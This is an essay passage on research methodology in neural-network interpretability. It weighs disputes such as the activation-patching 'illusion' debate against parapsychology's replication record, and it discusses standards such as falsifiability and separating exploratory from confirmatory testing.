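Interpretability researchers have had disputes that would have suited this method. One began in 2023, when Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda published *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Researchers use activation patching along a single direction to show that the direction carries a particular piece of information. Makelov and colleagues argued that a patch can change the output as expected even when the network does not normally use that direction.

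A small example shows how. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be a direction that tracks a concept but has no effect on the output. Let $\mathbf{e}$ be a direction at right angles to it that can affect the output but stays constant on ordinary text. Both have length 1. A researcher patches along a mixture of them, $\mathbf{v} = (\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e})/\sqrt{2}$, replacing the activation $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big[\mathbf{v}\cdot(\mathbf{x}_{\text{source}} - \mathbf{x})\big]\,\mathbf{v}$$

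If the two activations differ by $\delta$ along $\mathbf{d}$ and not at all along $\mathbf{e}$, the change is

$$\mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{x} = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,\mathbf{v} = \frac{\delta}{2}(\mathbf{d} + \mathbf{e})$$

The patch has moved the activation along $\mathbf{e}$, which ordinary text never does, and the output changes. Patching along $\mathbf{d}$ alone would not affect the output, and patching along $\mathbf{e}$ alone would change nothing because the two activations are equal along $\mathbf{e}$. A method that searches for the direction that gives the most successful patch may well find $\mathbf{v}$. Makelov and colleagues reported cases like this in language models, including on a task where the model chooses between two names.

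Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed a method of this kind, published *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* in early 2024. They argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered explanations that most people would consider good. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the directions. They also credited the original paper with moving the field forward.

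The arithmetic in the example is correct, so the dispute was mainly about what to call an illusion and how often it happens. A joint protocol would have separated those questions. The two groups could first have collected directions from small networks with known circuits and agreed which were genuine. They could then have tested every direction the same way, by removing the part that can't affect the output and repeating the patch, which makes the effect disappear in the example.

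If this test rejected many of the directions that both groups had accepted as genuine, Makelov's group would have had to abandon it. If it accepted those but rejected most of the directions that Wu's group found in a language model with its own preferred training and new test sentences, Wu's group would have had to accept that the problem was real. The groups would also have needed to agree beforehand on how much of the effect must survive. Otherwise, they could have argued over a patch that kept half its effect, much as the two sides did over the 30 ganzfeld studies.

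### Two explanations of group multiplication

Another dispute concerns small networks that learn to combine permutations. There are 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group and the combining operation multiplication. The network receives two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and has to output their product, $ab$.

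In *A Toy Model of Universality*, published in 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued that networks do this with matrices. If $\rho(a)$ is a matrix that stands for permutation $a$, the network multiplies the matrices for $a$ and $b$ and gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. When $c$ is the right answer, the matrices cancel to give the identity matrix, which has the highest possible score.

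Dashiell Stander and colleagues reached a different explanation in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, which studied networks trained on permutations of five and six objects. They found neurons that sort permutations into sets called cosets. For example, sorting the 120 permutations of five objects by which object ends up first gives five sets of 24. Combining several such sortings can narrow the possibilities to one answer. Both groups supported their explanations with measurements from inside the networks. The explanations are related, because a matrix for a permutation also records where it sends each object.

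In 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross applied a stricter test to these explanations in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, trying to turn each one into a mathematical proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy. Anyone can prove this for a small network by running it on all 14,400 pairs of permutations, but a good explanation should allow a shorter proof because it shows which calculations can be skipped. The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so a proof based on a poor explanation can guarantee only a low accuracy.

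Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. They found further structure in the networks and combined ideas from both into a new explanation. For permutations of five objects, this explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained, and the proof ran about three times as fast as checking every pair.

The guarantee doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation, which makes it an unusually good measure for a joint study. But Wu and colleagues had to translate other people's explanations into proofs, and the people who proposed those explanations might have found better proofs. A failed proof may mean that the explanation is incomplete or that the proof is clumsy. In a joint study, each group would have written the proof for its own explanation and applied it to the same networks as the others.

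They would also have had to decide how many networks an explanation must cover. If they had chosen half, the new explanation would have failed too.

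## Whether the comparison with parapsychology is fair

Interpretability researchers could copy parapsychologists' safeguards without agreeing that their own findings deserve the same suspicion. Some writers treat parapsychology as a control group for all of science, which would make its record a warning to every field. But neural networks differ from psi in ways that protect interpretability researchers from only some errors.

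### The control-group argument

In a drug trial, the patients who take a placebo show how many would have recovered without the drug. Crossman (2009), in *Parapsychology*, imagined a placebo for science: people who run experiments and publish journals like other scientists, but whose subject doesn't exist. Their positive results would show how often error, bias and fraud can produce a discovery unaided. Crossman thought parapsychologists already were such a group, and argued roughly as follows:

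- Psi doesn't exist, so every positive result about it is false.
- Parapsychologists use the methods that other scientists accept.
- They get positive results.
- Accepted methods can therefore produce positive results when there is nothing to find.

He concluded that scientists should tighten their procedures until parapsychologists who followed them would rarely find anything.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, had already put a similar idea into mathematics. He called a subject with nothing to discover a "null field". Suppose tests have a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, and bias turns a share $u$ of the remaining results from negative to positive. In a null field, the share of positive results is

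$$\alpha + (1 - \alpha)u$$

Wiseman and Watt found success rates of 46.6 per cent in unregistered papers on psi and 16 per cent in registered studies. If psi doesn't exist and $\alpha$ is 0.05, these rates imply that $u$ was about 44 per cent in the unregistered papers and about 12 per cent in the registered studies.

Suppose that research in another field is as biased as the unregistered papers, and that its tests detect 80 per cent of real effects. If half the hypotheses tested are true, 66 per cent of the positive results will be true, compared with 94 per cent without bias. If only one hypothesis in eleven is true, 16 per cent of the positive results will be true, compared with 62 per cent without bias.

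Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims were more common than many people suspected, but found "a degree of circularity" in Ioannidis's proof because his model severely limits what any study can show. With 44 per cent bias, for example, a positive result can multiply the odds of a hypothesis by at most about 2.1, even in a study large enough to detect every real effect. Assuming that much bias therefore leads to the conclusion that findings are unreliable. The calculation for the other field depends on the assumption that its researchers are as biased as parapsychologists.

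### Is there really nothing to find?

Crossman's argument also faces a charge of circularity. If parapsychologists get positive results with accepted methods, it isn't obvious what justifies calling the results false. Fradera (2018) points out in *Parapsychology has been unfairly sidelined, claims a new review of the field* that blaming the methods is logical only for someone who has already ruled out psi.

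The review, *The Experimental Evidence for Parapsychological Phenomena*, was by Etzel Cardeña (2018), a psychologist at Lund University. He concluded that the evidence for psi was comparable to that for established phenomena in psychology and other disciplines, and that poor studies, fraud and selective reporting could not readily explain it. Arthur Reber and James Alcock replied that psi would violate the laws of physics, so "the data are irrelevant". In *The Data Are Irrelevant*, Cardeña (2019) objected that dismissing the data abandons the scientific method. He noted that several physicists have proposed theories of psi, and that chemists once thought it impossible for one element to turn into another. In five surveys, between 3 and 14 per cent of scientists had called psi impossible.

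Cardeña is right that critics shouldn't refuse to look at the data, but his surveys don't show how many scientists think psi is likely, and a physicist's theory of psi isn't evidence that it occurs. Cardeña (2022), in *What Is Swept Under the Rug?*, also complains that starting with odds of $10^{20}$ to 1 against psi makes it unfalsifiable in practice. But 67 independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if psi exists, would outweigh those odds. The difficulty, as readers of Crossman's essay pointed out about even longer odds, is getting evidence that is independent. Repeating a card test can help distinguish psi from luck, but it can't rule out that the experimenter's face gives away the cards.

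The argument can avoid the circularity by starting from a claim that doesn't assume whether psi is real. Rabeyron, himself a psi researcher, says that either psi exists or hundreds of researchers over more than a century were fooled or fraudulent. The argument can then examine whether the effects shrink when experimenters improve their methods, as they should if they came from error but not if they are real.

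Most of this evidence points to error. Success rates were much lower in registered studies, and the believers and sceptics who repeated Bem's experiment together found no effect. Walleczek and colleagues cite other recent replications that used confirmatory methods and also found no effect. They add that the latest large ganzfeld meta-analysis, which did find an effect, relied mostly on exploratory studies, and that about 40 per cent of its studies had not been peer reviewed.

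Some evidence favours psi. According to Fradera, Cardeña's review covers 26 sets of data on whether people's bodies react to an emotional picture before they see it, and the better studies had larger effects. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis*, the simulation of ganzfeld experiments, fitted the real results well only when it allowed a true hit rate of about 27 per cent, two percentage points above chance. It left open whether the excess came from psi or from questionable practices it hadn't identified. The case against psi is strong, but it rests on experimental results that parapsychologists could still overturn.

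Interpretability researchers can make their own null field without waiting for the outcome. A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet researchers have got good interpretability scores from such networks. A reader of the Slate Star Codex essay on the control-group argument suggested secretly sabotaging experiments as another kind of placebo science. He said some physics departments do this to their students by miscalibrating equipment at night. A research group could give its members a scrambled network without telling them and see what they find.

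### Are the researchers comparable?

The claim that parapsychologists use accepted methods has good support. *Toward a Brighter Future for Psychology as an Observation Oriented Science* says that Bem followed the established protocol for psychological research in every way. Chris French, a psychologist and prominent sceptic, explains why he changed his mind in *Why I now believe parapsychology is a science not a pseudoscience*. Cardeña credits the field with the first systematic meta-analysis, in 1940.

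Parapsychologists and other scientists can use the same methods without being comparable as researchers. A reader of the Slate Star Codex essay suggested that parapsychologists might be more gullible or careless, and that their extra mistakes could produce about as many positive results as other scientists get with the help of real effects. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, conceded that he meant "control group" as a metaphor and that the comparison could not measure how often other scientists are wrong. Another reader defended parapsychologists by citing a 2003 comparison in which their journals did better than mainstream ones on criteria such as reporting negative results, but he admitted that most of these criteria have little to do with the quality of an experiment.

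The two groups may also have different incentives. A commenter on Crossman's essay observed that parapsychologists have to show that their subject exists, whereas biologists don't have to prove that life exists. A climatologist whose favourite theory fails still has a climate to study, and an interpretability researcher in the same position still has networks to study. But someone who has spent years on sparse autoencoders has more at stake if the latents turn out to mean little.

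Parapsychologists got positive results with the methods that were normal before psychology's reforms. They get far fewer with stricter methods, which is roughly what Crossman wanted from a control group. Cardeña's comparison with established psychology is also less reassuring than it sounds. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* cites a 2015 project that repeated 100 psychology studies. Significant results appeared in 97 per cent of the original studies but only 36 per cent of the repeats.

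Crossman's conclusion that accepted methods can produce positive results when there is no real effect is therefore well supported, but we can't infer from parapsychology how many findings about features and circuits are false.

### How networks differ from psi

| Difference | Error it removes or reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A trained network certainly contains learned computation | Studying something that doesn't exist | Describing the computation wrongly |
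| Anyone with the weights can read every activation | Bad records, and data that nobody else can check | Finding a chance match among so many measurements |
| Interventions are cheap and repeatable | Mistaking a correlation for a cause | Reporting only the best intervention, or one explanation of several |
| Many effects are large | Mistaking luck or a small leak for an effect | Attributing a large effect to the wrong source |

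The most important difference is that neural networks do contain learned computation, so interpretability as a whole isn't a null field. But this is much weaker evidence for any particular claim. Depression is partly heritable, so genes for it must exist, yet the favourite candidate genes turned out to have little to do with it. Ioannidis describes a search through 100,000 genetic variants, of which ten really affect the risk of schizophrenia. If a study can detect 60 per cent of real effects and uses a significance threshold of 0.05, a variant that barely passes has about a 0.12 per cent chance of being one of the ten.

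A researcher can also find the right neuron and describe it wrongly. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on text in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine form in Spanish. If the neuron responds to "doctor", the model is biased, but if it responds to "male", the model is only using correct grammar. To tell which, a researcher has to test the neuron on a sentence where the two don't occur together, such as one about a male nurse, rather than on more sentences like those in the training text.

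Interpretability researchers can read every activation, so unlike parapsychologists, they don't have to trust a colleague's notes on what a subject said. Running the same text through the same network gives the same numbers, apart from small rounding differences, so invented data is easy to detect, at least when the weights are public. For most of the strongest models, only the developer can check. Exact repetition can also give false confidence, because running the same ten transcripts a hundred times still provides only ten pieces of evidence.

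The ease of intervening on a network is a larger advantage. Rabeyron worries that experimenters could influence a test of psi through psi itself, but nobody thinks a researcher's hopes can alter a network's weights. Those hopes can affect a study only in ordinary ways, such as by changing which prompts the researcher writes or which results they report, and blinding and preregistration guard against many of these effects.

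Researchers have also used interventions to get practical results. Lee and colleagues mention that Adam Karvonen and colleagues improved a model's performance on programming tasks by using SAE features for regular expressions, a notation for matching text. But Lee and colleagues say that many interventions affect several behaviours at once, work on some inputs but not on similar ones, or have the same effect as an intervention on a different feature. In one case they cite, researchers identified a feature for refusing requests in chat-style text, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

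Large effects are most useful for ruling out luck. According to Fradera, meta-analyses of card guessing and similar tests find an effect size of about 0.02, which corresponds to calling a coin toss correctly 51 per cent of the time. An experimenter would need about 15,500 guesses for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, and a tiny leak of information could produce the same result. Neither luck nor a tiny leak could explain Yavuz's result, in which replacing the activations of 12 chosen neurons changed a model's preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing those of random neurons never did.

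A large effect can still have the wrong explanation. Hubert Pearce could have got his very high card-guessing scores by seeing the cards. Ioannidis warns that very large effects may be a sign of large bias. A researcher who pushes a network's activation far beyond its normal range can change the output dramatically by a route that the model never uses on ordinary text.

### Structure too rich to be noise

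The interpretability researchers Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn make the strongest defence of less formal work in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They argue that a young field can't copy the habits of a mature one. A physicist can design an experiment to decide between two theories of gravity because there are only a few serious candidates. A nineteenth-century physicist wondering what powers the Sun would not have considered nuclear reactions, and no test of the other theories would have suggested them. Interpretability researchers aren't sure that "features" are the right thing to look for.

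A single number can also hide what matters. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have the same means, standard deviations and correlations, but one graph shows a scattered line, another a smooth curve, and a third an almost perfect straight line with one outlier. In the fourth, the correlation depends entirely on a single point. Olah and Jermyn say that some papers invent a measure of a property and evaluate it very carefully without establishing that it tracks the property. They describe their own mistake with a new way of training dictionaries, whose summary statistics looked promising until they inspected the features and realised the numbers were misleading.

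They acknowledge that it is "exceedingly easy" to fool oneself with qualitative research. Their best protection is what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it "cannot be an artifact of measurement or have come from another source". Such a pattern must reflect something in the object, even if the researcher doesn't understand it. It would be convincing even if the researcher had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting things and reported none of them.

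This reasoning is sound for luck, but the condition about other sources is much harder to satisfy, because a pattern's complexity doesn't show where the pattern came from.

Olah and Jermyn's first example is Robert Hooke, who looked at thin slices of cork through a microscope in the 1660s and saw rows of tiny compartments, which he called cells. A bad lens could not have added hundreds of neat boxes, though it can blur an image or add coloured fringes. The way he cut the cork might conceivably have produced them, so it matters that other people saw them in other plants with other microscopes. Hooke had found something real, though he didn't know he was looking at the walls of dead cells. Biologists did not conclude that all plants and animals are made of cells until the 1830s.

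Curve detectors are neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves at particular angles. When researchers display the weights connecting these neurons, they see an orderly pattern. The pattern can't come from the image the network is processing, because the weights are the same for every image.

The researchers may also have created some of the pattern, since they choose the neurons and arrange them by angle. A neuron's preferred angle depends partly on its incoming weights, so sorting by angle would put similar weights together and create some order even in a random network. Sorting a randomised network the same way would show how much. The sorting probably doesn't account for the whole pattern, because the weights also vary in an orderly way with position in the image. Olah and Jermyn claim only that "there's clearly something there", which seems right.

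Saliency maps fail the test, as Olah and Jermyn recognise. When a map outlines a bird in fine detail, the outline may come from the photograph. Randomising the classifier's weights revealed this problem for some kinds of map, but a researcher who applies the condition about other sources should be suspicious before running any experiment.

The canals of Mars are a harder case because the lines came from the observer. In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported a network of lines on the planet and called them *canali*, or channels. From 1894 the American Percival Lowell mapped hundreds of them from his observatory in Arizona, and argued that Martians had built them to carry water from the polar ice. The maps were detailed and geometrical, and several observers reported similar lines, so nobody could have dismissed them as random marks.

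In 1903 the British astronomer Walter Maunder published an experiment in which schoolboys copied pictures of Mars that had spots and shading but no canals. Some of the boys drew straight lines, apparently because the eye joins up details too faint to see separately. Observers who knew the published maps also knew where to expect the lines. In 1909 Eugène Antoniadi looked through a much larger telescope near Paris and saw many of the lines break up into irregular patches. Photographs from the Mariner 4 spacecraft in 1965 showed craters and no canals.

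Hooke's drawing of cells and the drawings of Martian canals both involved interpretation, but cells became clearer with better microscopes, while the canals disappeared with better telescopes. Interpretability researchers can apply a similar test to a latent by examining its weaker activations, its response to new kinds of text, and its effects on the model's output. If the latent's label is right, the extra detail should make the label more precise.

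This also suggests that evidence of structure is safest when it comes from the weights. A pattern in the weights depends on the network and how someone displayed it, but a theme shared by the examples that most strongly activate a latent also depends on the text and the reader. Bolukbasi's annotators found themes just as often in random directions.

### What strict standards would cost

Lee and colleagues propose three standards for interpretability. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that repeated analyses find the same mechanism. It should also be predictive, meaning that it says what will happen in new conditions. They rated four common families of methods:

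| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which must base their answers on concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show where a model's attention heads draw information from | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three standards. The ratings are judgements in a position paper, with no scoring procedure that another group could repeat. They also apply to methods, although falsifiability depends mostly on the claim. For example, an SAE can be used to support the claim "This latent has something to do with deception", which is hard to refute, or a label tested against a stated threshold on new transcripts, which is easy to refute. The low rating for reproducibility is harder to dispute, since Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose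 reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

If journals required all three standards for every observation, they would probably reject useful work. Hooke could not have said in advance what he would see in cork, or what result would prove him wrong. A researcher who must preregister a measure before looking at any examples may also choose a bad measure and apply it carefully, which is what Olah and Jermyn fear.

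*Entertaining Without Endorsing* (2018), an article about how scientists should treat psi, recommends a liberal standard for entertaining a claim and a very strict one for endorsing it. This approach suits interpretability well. Suppose researchers have 1,000 hunches about latents, and 100 are right. If a quick look keeps 80 per cent of the right hunches and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, 80 right and 45 wrong hunches remain. A confirmatory test on new data, with the same error rates, then leaves 64 right and about two wrong.

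If enthusiastic researchers let 30 per cent of the wrong hunches through the quick look, they have to run 350 confirmatory tests instead of 125. They still end up with 64 right labels, along with 13 or 14 wrong ones. Careless exploration therefore wastes effort but is tolerable, provided the confirmatory tests don't share its biases. Strictness at the beginning could do more damage. If only 30 of the 100 right hunches could meet a strict standard before anyone had studied them properly, researchers would abandon the other 70.

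The two standards help only if researchers run the confirmatory tests. Walleczek and colleagues say that parapsychology has never got beyond the exploratory phase after more than 100 years of laboratory work. They blame after-the-fact analyses and results that nobody could repeat.
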